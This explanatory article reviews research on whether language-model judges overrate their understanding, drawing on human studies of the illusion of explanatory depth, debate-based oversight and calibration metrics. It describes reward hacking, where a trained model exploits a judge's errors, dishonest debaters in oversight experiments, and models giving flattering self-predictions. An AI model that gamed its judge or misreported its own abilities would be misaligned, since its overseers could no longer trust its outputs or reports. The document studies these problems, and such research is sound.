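# Do language models that act as judges overrate their understanding of how things work?

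## Model judges, debate and the question of overrated understanding

A model judge is a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) whose task is to decide which answer is right or how good an answer is. Developers use model judges to grade other models and to supply the rewards for training them. Safety researchers also study them as supervisors of more capable systems, where the judge has to rule on questions it could not have settled alone. Many of those questions are about how something works, such as what a drug does in the body or why a program fails. A judge can get such a question wrong because it lacks knowledge, or because it overrates its own understanding and dismisses an argument it should have followed.

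People tend to rate their understanding of how things work higher than their explanations warrant, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They usually lower the rating when they try to write out the mechanism step by step. No published study appears to have repeated the whole human experiment with language models, so most of the evidence on whether model judges also overrate their understanding is indirect.

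### What a model judge does

A judge receives the material to assess, a standard such as accuracy or fluency, and sometimes a reference answer. It may see one item at a time, a pair or a longer list. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adopts an earlier survey's scheme, in which the judge can return a result (a score, a ranking or a label), an explanation of that result, and suggestions for improvement. The judge usually works from a short written prompt. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, tells the model it is an expert evaluator, asks for a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and leaves a space for step-by-step reasoning before the score. It has no separate space for the judge to report how well it understands the subject. The guide recommends supplying a reference answer on factual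 tasks, where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

The same survey sorts the uses of model judges into measuring performance, improving models and building datasets. The second use matters most here. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model this way on mathematics problems. They chose a smaller, weaker model as the judge to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises a stronger one. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of favourable votes, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. A model trained this way can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call reward hacking. If a judge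 consistently misunderstands how something works, training will reward answers that fit the mistake.

### How a debate runs

Debate is an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with a human judge in mind. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to some limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. (The original rules let both debaters give the same answer, but most later experiments assign them opposite ones.) The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this zero-sum game.

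Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements, but the answer would have depended on which one came last. The debate therefore continues until a debater has no further statement that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels able to decide sooner.

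Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models to judge debates. Each question came with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each debater had to defend one of them. Debates ran for three rounds by default. In one version, both debaters wrote at the same time and saw only earlier rounds; in another, the second debater could also read what the first had just written. The judge read the debaters' arguments, but not their private reasoning, before giving a verdict. The researchers compared the judge's accuracy with that of the same model answering the question directly. Without that comparison, a right verdict could reflect only what the judge already knew.

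In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had human and model judges choose an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading a debate. The two sets of responses show which judges changed their answers and how confident they were at the start.

A newer format replaces the second answer with a critic. One model proposes a solution, another comments on it, and the judge rules the solution right or wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the critic may agree with the proposer. The judge's task is harder than it first appears, because the critic's objection is useful only if the judge checks it against the problem instead of just noting that the critic objected.

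### Why the judge's view of its own understanding matters

An OpenAI team ran early debates between people on physics puzzles that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes as simple but counterintuitive. In one example from *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts.

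The water level stays the same when the ice melts. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice fills the volume that the cube had been pushing aside. The wrong answer is also easy to argue for, because the bubble takes up room below the surface and the level might seem to drop when the air escapes. Someone who mistakes a rough idea of floating for a full one may find this argument so natural that the correct explanation sounds like a trick. Barnes and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often argued this way, dividing the problem up wrongly and then making claims that were individually true.

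Irving and colleagues anticipated a general form of this problem. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In the ice puzzle, the missing premise is that a floating object's weight alone determines how much water it displaces. One remedy they suggest is to find out which questions the judge cannot reliably decide and use debate only for the others. If that sorting relies on the judge's own report, it is only as reliable as the report, and a judge that overrates its understanding would let through questions it cannot reliably decide.

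The harm from such a mistake depends on the format. When a judge checks a single proposed solution, Elasky and colleagues consider wrongful acceptance worse for training than wrongful rejection, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. In a debate between two opposing answers, that distinction disappears, because a judge that rejects a true but surprising answer also rewards the false one.

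Some evidence suggests that a judge's starting position matters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) grouped human judges by their prior views on COVID-19 for this reason, and Carro and colleagues report that judges who began less confident gained more from debate. The evidence for model judges is weaker. In the DeepMind training experiments, critics learned only slowly to persuade the judge, even when the researchers rewarded them for pointing it towards the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been "too noisy and stubborn", but that is a guess about one small model. Stubbornness can also be appropriate, since a judge that understands floating should resist the bubble story however well a debater tells it. Making judges less confident about everything would make them easier to mislead, so the aim should be to lower their confidence only where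 their understanding is poor.

### Two questions to keep apart

The first question is whether a model judge rates its understanding higher than its explanations support. Answering it requires the model's rating of how well it understands a mechanism, its explanation of that mechanism, and an independent score for the explanation on the same scale. These can be collected without holding a debate.

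The second question is whether making a judge explain a mechanism changes its confidence and its verdicts. The natural test is to give the same judge the same cases with and without the explaining step. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. A judge might badly overrate its understanding, write a poor explanation, and still give the same verdict. Another might rate its understanding accurately but change its verdict because writing out the steps brought up a fact it had not used. The change could also be for the worse, if writing the explanation leads the judge to accept the bubble story. A study that reports only a drop in confidence therefore doesn't show whether the judging improved.

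### Confidence and chain of thought

Researchers rarely ask models to rate their own understanding. Instead, they ask how likely an answer is to be right, and they measure this in several ways. One is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a model reports in words or numbers, as in "I am 80% sure". Another is token probability, which the model calculates internally at each step of writing for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

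Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, who found that many judges' confidence well exceeded their accuracy, used both measures. For a judge that must answer A or B, they took the model's raw scores for the two letters, l(A) and l(B), and turned them into probabilities:

p(A) = e^l(A) / (e^l(A) + e^l(B))

With raw scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, p(A) is 0.73, and the judge's confidence is the larger of the two probabilities. The researchers also tried a third measure that needs no access to the model's internals. They asked the judge the same question ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted how often the most common verdict appeared.

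A finding about a model's stated confidence can't be assumed to hold for confidence measured from token probabilities, or vice versa. Across four models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.32 to 0.43 between stated confidence and a corrected measure based on token probabilities. Studies also disagree about which measure is more accurate, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical.

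Chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It makes token probability harder to interpret, because the probability of each token depends on all the text before it. A judge that has just written "so the level stays the same" may put nearly all its probability on the matching answer letter, even if its reasoning was weak. Chain of thought also differs from a mechanistic explanation, which is a step-by-step account of how the parts of something cause what it does. For example, a judge can reason at length about which debater quoted more evidence without explaining why ice floats.

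### Three scores for ten judgments

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Poor calibration biases the rankings and win rates based on the judge's verdicts. Yet *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families.

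Suppose a judge decides ten two-answer questions, gets six right, and states its confidence each time. The figures are invented.

| Stated confidence | Judgments | Right | Wrong | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 20 points |
| 85% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 35 points |
| 65% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 15 points |

Expected calibration error groups judgments into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of judgments in each bin. Here that gives 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.25, where zero would be perfect. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and it is unstable in small samples. For example, one more right answer in the bottom row would raise that row's accuracy from 50% to 100%.

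The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each judgment and its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A right verdict at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares, while a wrong one at 95% adds 0.9025. This judge's ten squares sum to 2.945, for a score of about 0.29. Lower is better, so the judge did worse than one that said 50% every time, which would have scored 0.25.

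AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) defines it as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties broken at random. For example, six right verdicts and four wrong ones make 24 pairs, each with one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half gives 15 out of 24, or 0.625, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

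Calibration error and AUROC can change independently. If the judge lowered every confidence by 15 points, its calibration error would fall from 0.25 to 0.10 while its AUROC stayed at 0.625. If it gave 60% confidence on every question, its calibration error would be zero and its AUROC 0.5. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, but its confidence wouldn't help identify which verdicts need checking. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out this problem. An explaining step could likewise improve calibration without improving AUROC if it merely lowered the judge's confidence on every question.

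All three scores need a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each case, and verdicts supply both. Explanations are harder to mark this way, since an explanation of the melting ice cube may get the displaced water right and the air bubble wrong. A perfect score on verdicts also does not establish understanding, because a judge that had memorised the answer to the ice puzzle could give it correctly with 100% confidence without understanding why the water level stays the same.

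## What explaining a mechanism does to people's confidence and opinions

Psychologists measure the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to rate how well they understand something, explain it, and then rate their understanding again. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University introduced the procedure in 2002, beginning with 16 Yale students. Later researchers have applied it to household devices, earthquakes, mental disorders and government policies. They agree that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain, but disagree about whether people's opinions also change.

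### The original procedure

In the first stage, participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7 by reading illustrated sample explanations of how a crossbow works, which show low, middling and high levels of understanding. They then rate how well they understand each item on a long list. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study that describes the stages, the original list had 48 items, including a can opener and a zip.

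Next, participants write a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, re-rating each one immediately after explaining it. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson used the same kind of prompt, which asks participants to explain how each step causes the next and to give "as complete a story as you can, with no gaps".

Someone explaining a zip might start by writing that pulling up the slider makes the teeth lock together. That describes what a zip does, but a mechanistic explanation also has to cover how the slider does it. Two channels at the top of the slider merge into one, which brings the rows of teeth together at an angle, so that each tooth slots between two teeth on the other side. On the way down, a wedge inside the slider forces the rows apart. A person can use zips every day for decades without needing to know this.

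The original version had two further stages. Participants answered a question that they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. For a lock, the question might be how to open it without the key. They then read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) describes a shorter version as standard, in which participants stop after giving their own explanation and re-rating their understanding.

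The main result is the re-rating drop, which is self-rated understanding before explaining minus self-rated understanding after. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices and explained one. Their average rating for the device they explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60, a drop of 0.39 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their ratings started near the middle of the scale, so they had not claimed to be experts.

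Wilson discusses the objection that the drop in ratings is only regression to the mean, which cannot easily explain why the average falls. Unusually high or low scores tend to move towards the average when researchers measure them again. This should pull high ratings down and low ratings up, leaving the average of the whole group about where it was.

### Why facts and procedures show little or no drop

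Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop in confidence when they asked people about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives than of mechanisms. This contrast is the main reason for distinguishing the illusion from general overconfidence, which should make people overrate their knowledge of capitals too.

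A likely reason is that people can easily check some kinds of knowledge while making the first rating. Someone rating their knowledge of Norway's capital can try to recall its name. Someone who cooks pasta has carried out the whole procedure and noticed when a step went wrong. But using a zip doesn't test whether someone understands its mechanism, because the zip works either way.

Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people attend to a device's visible parts and neglect the hidden ones, or mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. Everyday language encourages the second mistake. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves would not help. A participant who reads the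 rating question this way may be accurately rating how well they know how to use the device, which is easier than knowing its mechanism.

Part of the drop in participants' ratings of their understanding could come from learning what the researchers meant by "understand". Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raised a similar objection about vague rating instructions. In their second experiment, Meyers and colleagues tried to address this by telling participants, before both ratings, to consider whether they could state how each step causes the next, in one chain from start to finish. Ratings still fell by nearly as much as before, so a change in how participants interpreted the question is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

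The kinds of knowledge that explaining affects are less clearly separated than the early results suggested. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports six preregistered experiments (the researcher recorded the plans in advance). Explaining familiar film plots lowered people's ratings of how well they understood them, contrary to the 2002 result, but explaining common procedures did not. When the list mixed procedures with other items, the drop disappeared. The size of the drop may therefore depend on what else people rate, as well as on the item itself.

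### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of another

The usual account of the drop in confidence is that explaining reveals specific gaps in understanding. Someone who tries to explain a zip finds that they can't say how the teeth come together, so they lower their rating of how well they understand zips. On this account, they should have no reason to change their rating for snow.

Meyers and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments. Participants rated six items, explained one, and then re-rated all six. The first two experiments used only devices, and the third added natural phenomena, such as how snow forms, and economic questions, such as how trade with China affects Americans. In the second and third experiments, a control group typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

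| Experiment | Task between the ratings | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained the item | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Explained a different item | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Explained the item | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Explained a different item | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Copied a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Explained the item | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Explained a different item | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
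| 3 | Copied a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings fell for items people had not explained, even items from another field. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards but lowered their ratings for everything else, and the same happened with snow. Discovering a gap in one explanation can't account for lower ratings on the other items.

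The control group's ratings fell too. People may give higher ratings the first time they answer any question about themselves, or they may take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. Whatever the reason, a study that only compares ratings before and after an explanation will overstate the explanation's effect. Ratings for the explained item fell by 0.17 points more than the control group's in the second experiment, and by only 0.06 points more in the third.

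The averages in the table fell further for unexplained items, but Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied from item to item. Other studies disagree about whether ratings fall further for unexplained items. In Wilson's first experiment, 69 students rated twelve devices and explained six, and their ratings fell further for the other six. However, they re-rated those six last, after writing all their explanations, so by then they had more experience of struggling to explain things. By Wilson's account, the first experiment in Roeder's dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, found a smaller drop for unexplained items.

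Explaining a device may still reveal specific gaps in what people know about it. Wilson's research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning the times one part acts on another, as when the slider pushes a tooth. The drop in ratings was about 0.08 points smaller for each additional link, so people whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more. The quality of the explanations did not predict how far ratings fell for devices that people had not explained.

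The Waterloo thesis, which used ChatGPT to score explanations, found a similar pattern. People's ratings dropped more when their first rating was further above the quality of their explanation, but only for the items they explained. Some of that correlation could be arithmetic, since the drop and the gap between rating and quality are both calculated from the first rating, and an accidentally high one would increase both. Wilson's count of causal links is less open to this problem. The thesis concludes that explaining reveals gaps in people's knowledge of the explained item and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

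A drop in people's ratings of their understanding can help separate what they understand from what they don't only to the extent that it depends on the quality of their explanations. A uniform drop would not help, and neither would a uniform cut in a judge's confidence.

### Explaining a mechanism and giving reasons

In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested whether people who become less sure that they understand a policy also change their opinion of it. They used six American policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions.

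In their first experiment, 198 people rated their understanding of all six policies, explained how two of them work, and then rated those two again. Average rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. Participants also rated their support for each policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured how extreme an opinion was by its distance from the midpoint of 4, so ratings of 2 and 6 both counted as 2. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28.

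People might have moderated their opinions only because they felt they ought to after explaining poorly. To check this, the researchers had the other 111 participants state their opinions only after explaining. Those opinions had an average extremity of 1.19, lower than the first group's starting point. People whose self-rated understanding fell further also tended to be less certain of their opinions. Fernbach and colleagues infer that explaining made people uncertain and that uncertainty moderated their views. However, they measured certainty only after the explanation, so they can't establish that order.

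In the second experiment, one group explained how a policy works, and the other listed reasons for their own position on it. An explanation of a flat tax has to trace how a single rate would change what people on different incomes pay and what the government collects. A reason can be as short as "everyone should pay the same share". It can rest on a value, a rule or something the person has heard, without any knowledge of how the tax would operate.

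Self-rated understanding fell both among people who explained a mechanism and among people who listed reasons. It fell less in the second group, and most of that fall came from participants who could not think of any reasons. Opinions became more moderate after explanations but did not change after reasons. The evidence for this difference in opinions was thin, because the comparison involved 112 people and only just passed the conventional threshold for significance.

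In the third experiment, 92 people could keep a 20-cent bonus or give it to a group campaigning for or against the policy they had written about. Among those who began with the strongest opinions, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained the mechanism.

### The attempts to replicate the change in opinions

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the comparison between explanations and reasons with 306 people and then with 405, and the donation experiment with 343. Self-rated understanding fell after people explained the policies, as it had in 2013. But their opinions did not become more moderate, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance.

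These experiments had samples about three to four times as large as the original study's, so they had a much better chance of detecting an effect on opinions. Crawford and Ruscio also used a "small telescopes" analysis to test whether each effect was big enough for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of finding it, and only one effect passed.

A larger study found a change in the opposite direction, with people holding more extreme positions after setting out their understanding of a policy. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications and extensions with 5,139 people in Hong Kong, on more controversial policies than those in the 2013 experiments. Perhaps people who care strongly about a policy respond to a request to explain it by listing reasons to support it. But the setting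 also differed from that of the American studies in several ways, any of which could have contributed.

FORRT's catalogue of replications lists these two attempts and no successful one in its entry *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018), in *I know that I know nothing*, tested a related hypothesis, that people who had just explained a policy would be less prejudiced against groups whose views differ from their own, and it also failed. In the first experiment, with 296 people, the effect appeared only among political moderates. It did not reappear in the second, with 492, even though explaining lowered people's sense of understanding.

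In the second experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, 41% of the people assigned to explain mechanisms did not finish, compared with 25% of those assigned to give reasons. If the people who found explaining hardest were the ones who left, the two groups were no longer comparable by the end. Meyers and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in their third experiment, which had 119 people in the explaining group and 145 in the control group. They point out that if dropout were causing the fall in ratings, the fall should have been larger in that experiment than in their second, where the groups were closer in size, but it was smaller.

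### Explaining first and openness to persuasion

Explaining a policy might make people more willing to listen to an argument, even if it does not moderate their opinions by itself. This is closer to what happens in a debate. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* (Humiston, 2023), a master's thesis at MIT, tested this possibility directly.

Humiston first confirmed, with a much larger sample than earlier studies, that explaining a policy lowers self-rated understanding. The next experiment varied both whether people explained a policy and whether they received a persuasive message about it. Humiston expected the message to have more effect on people who had explained the policy, since they had just lowered their estimate of their own understanding, but they changed their position less than people who had not explained anything.

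Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*. In several studies, people saw what either economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue, and could then revise their own view. Without an explaining task, they gave the economists' opinions no more weight than the public's. After failing to explain how the issue worked, they moved further towards the economists' view. Explaining something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off, had the same effect.

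The two results can both be right, because Humiston gave participants an argument to assess, while the 2020 studies told them what a group of people believed. Someone who has just found that they don't understand a subject may reasonably rely more on experts and less on their own reaction to an argument they can't check. None of the experiments tested this explanation. If it is correct, explaining a mechanism may be poor preparation for judging a debate, because the judge has two opposing arguments and no expert consensus to rely on.

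### Why justifying an answer can raise confidence in it

Long before the 2013 experiments, psychologists had evidence that some kinds of explaining make people more committed to a view. Fernbach and colleagues cite three works for this. In 1977, Ross, Lepper and colleagues examined how explaining real and hypothetical events changes how likely people think those events are. In 1978, Tesser wrote about how people change their attitudes by thinking, without new information. In 1995, Hirt and Markman studied having people explain more than one possible outcome as a remedy.

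Fernbach and colleagues reconcile this work with their own by arguing that people who write a justification for a position can search for considerations that support it and ignore the rest, while people who explain a mechanism have to supply each step in turn, including the ones they don't know.

Their own data support only part of this account. Listing reasons did not make opinions more extreme on average, but it did when the reason was an evaluation of the policy, such as calling it a good or bad idea. Crawford and Ruscio, with larger samples, found that justifying a prior belief strengthened it. The older finding is therefore better supported than the claim that explaining mechanisms moderates opinions.

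The wording of the task therefore matters. In the puzzle about the melting ice cube, a person told to "explain why the water level falls" is being asked to justify a wrong answer. They can do so by describing the air bubble and how much room it takes up, and become surer of the mistake. If they are told instead to "explain what happens to the water as the ice melts, step by step", they aren't committed to an answer and have to say how much water the cube displaces. Even then, they can write out a false mechanism without noticing that anything is wrong.

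### The human baseline

The best-supported finding is that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain a mechanism. Fernbach and colleagues, Crawford and Ruscio, Voelkel and colleagues, and Humiston all found this for policies. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* reports the same drop for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. In Wilson's second experiment, some of the drop remained a week later.

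The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. People's ratings of their understanding typically fall by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the seven-point scale after they explain an item, but in experiments by Meyers and colleagues, ratings fell by 0.15 to 0.19 points when people merely rated themselves twice. Any comparison with language models needs a similar control for repeated rating. Good evidence shows that ratings also fall for items people have not explained, and weaker evidence suggests that the fall also tracks specific gaps in their understanding. Explaining procedures seems to have little or no effect on ratings, and the results for narratives conflict.

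The evidence for effects on opinion is weak. The larger replications contradict the claim that explaining a policy makes people more moderate, and the few experiments on openness to persuasion have conflicting results. Even a reliable shift towards moderate opinions would not show that people had become better judges, because a question such as whether to adopt a flat tax has no agreed right answer.

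## What it means for a model to overrate its understanding

In most of the human experiments, the evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth is that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. This is weaker evidence with a language model, which may lower its rating for reasons other than finding a gap in its knowledge. It is safer to measure how far the model's first rating exceeds the quality of its explanation, and to measure any drop in its rating separately.

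### Two formulas

Suppose a model rates its understanding of a zip from 1 to 7, explains how a zip works, and then rates its understanding again. Someone scores the explanation on the same scale without seeing either rating.

overrating = first rating − explanation score

re-rating drop = first rating − second rating

The overrating that remains after the model has explained is the second rating minus the explanation score, which equals the original overrating minus the drop. Zero means explaining corrected the rating exactly, and a negative number means the model now underrates itself. The figures below are invented.

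| Model | First rating | Explanation score | Second rating | Overrating | Re-rating drop | Overrating left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Model A writes that the slider pushes the teeth together but doesn't explain how, and it keeps its high rating. Model B describes the channels and the wedge correctly but lowers its rating anyway. A study that recorded only drops in rating would find the illusion in B and miss it in A. Only Model C behaves as the usual account of the human experiment predicts.

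Subtracting the scorer's rating from the model's self-rating measures overrating only if a 5 stands for the same level of understanding in both. A scorer who is one point too harsh adds a point to every model's measured overrating, so comparisons between models with the same scorer are more reliable than any single model's figure.

An independent score needs a human expert, or at least a reference explanation that an expert has checked. Using another model as the scorer would be cheaper, but two models that had learned the same mistaken account of zips could each rate the other's explanation as excellent. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that models' self-reports and model judges could agree with each other while both differ from human raters, and that checking whether the judges agree among themselves would not reveal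 this. The study compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of 2,500 samples of their behaviour by 151 people and three model judges. Self-description matched behaviour on only one of five traits, verbosity.

### Overconfidence, fabrication and false accounts of oneself

Overrating one's understanding of a whole mechanism is different from being overconfident in a single answer, which is either right or wrong. A model that has memorised the answer to the ice puzzle can be rightly sure of it and still overrate its understanding of floating. Another model can understand floating well but be far too sure of a sum it got wrong.

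Fabrication, which is presenting invented material as fact, is different from overrating one's understanding. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. A model that invents a magnet inside the zip's slider has fabricated a part, but if it rated its understanding at 1 or 2, it has not overrated it. A model can also overrate its understanding without writing anything false, if its explanation is too vague to deserve the rating.

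Sarkar focuses on what happens when someone asks a model to explain its own output. The model runs again to produce the explanation, predicting one token after another. Sarkar argues that the explanation cannot reflect the weights, training data or internal activity behind the first output if the second run has no access to them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

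This argument does not apply to an explanation of how a zip works, which is a claim about the world. Anyone can check it by taking a zip apart, whatever went on inside the model. Sarkar similarly says that people using a system that writes spreadsheet formulas need to know how a formula works far more than how the model came to write it. A judge makes a claim about the world when it explains what happens to the water as the ice melts, and a claim about itself when it explains why it ruled for the second debater.

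Some later work is more favourable to models' explanations of themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its behaviour helped other models predict that behaviour, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained their answers by identifying a small change to the input that should change the answer. Larger models were much better at finding changes that worked. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) adds that people can't observe their own brain mechanisms either, and also explain themselves at the level of content. These are good replies to the claim that self-explanations are worthless, but they don't refute Sarkar's narrower point, because an explanation can help predict what a model will do without describing how the model did it.

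The rating in the overrating formula is also a claim about the model itself, so doubts about self-reports apply to the rating but not to the explanation.

### What a self-rating measures

When a model rates its understanding of zips at 6, it may be drawing on information about its own knowledge or on a general idea of what AI assistants know. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to distinguish these two sources in models' predictions of their own behaviour. They measured how models acted in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. In one evaluation, a model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of a range of academic subjects when a user pushed back.

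When models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves were almost unrelated to their behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Naming the model as the subject mainly made the answers more flattering. It lowered predicted rates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points when models had only a description, and raised predicted scores on ability tests.

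None of these evaluations had models rate how well they understood a mechanism. The closest was the test of ability, where models largely had trouble with the same subjects and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. If the same is true of mechanisms, a generic rating could be roughly right about which ones a model will explain badly. The flattering shift is a bigger problem for measuring overrating, because it directly raises the first rating.

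Asking a model for a rating can also change the state the rating is meant to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate things such as how happy or focused they were during a conversation. They compared the ratings with readings from probes, which estimate a property from a model's internal activity. The ratings were only weakly related to readings from before the question and much more closely related to readings from after it. Asking about the length of the model's last reply shifted the readings as much as asking for a rating did.

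Happiness is very different from understanding, and these models had at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Still, a re-rating experiment involves asking the same question twice, and asking it the first time may affect the second answer. People's ratings also fell a little when they only rated themselves twice.

### How models compute stated confidence

Researchers know more about how models produce stated confidence than about how they rate their understanding. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when someone requests it. Most of their experiments tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

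Researchers examined the model's internal activity at the line break just after its answer. A model processes text from left to right, so it had not yet processed the request for a confidence rating. When the researchers pushed this activity in a high-confidence or low-confidence direction, the stated confidence moved the same way. When they copied the activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Blocking the model's direct access to the question and answer when it gave its rating made almost no difference.

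Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question just after writing it, stores the result and retrieves it when asked. This evaluation seems largely separate from token probabilities, which explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity just after the answer explained 38%. The main pattern also appeared in two smaller models, one of which reasons at length before answering.

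If self-rated understanding works in a similar way, a drop in the model's rating after it explains is harder to interpret. When the model gives its first rating, it has written nothing about the zip that it could evaluate, so that rating must come from something else, perhaps the topic's familiarity. The second rating could come from evaluating the explanation it has just written. The drop would then be the difference between two kinds of judgement. This is a conjecture, since Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in answers, most of them only a few words long.

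A model can also be more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly and replaced each wrong answer with the right one before asking for confidence. In some cases, the models had been confident in the wrong answer and were much less confident in the right one. In others, confidence rose or hardly changed.

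Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated confidence to a small set of internal components, many of which recurred across question sets. Adjusting those components cut one model's calibration error from 0.49 to 0.11. Some of that gain could come from lowering the model's confidence on everything.

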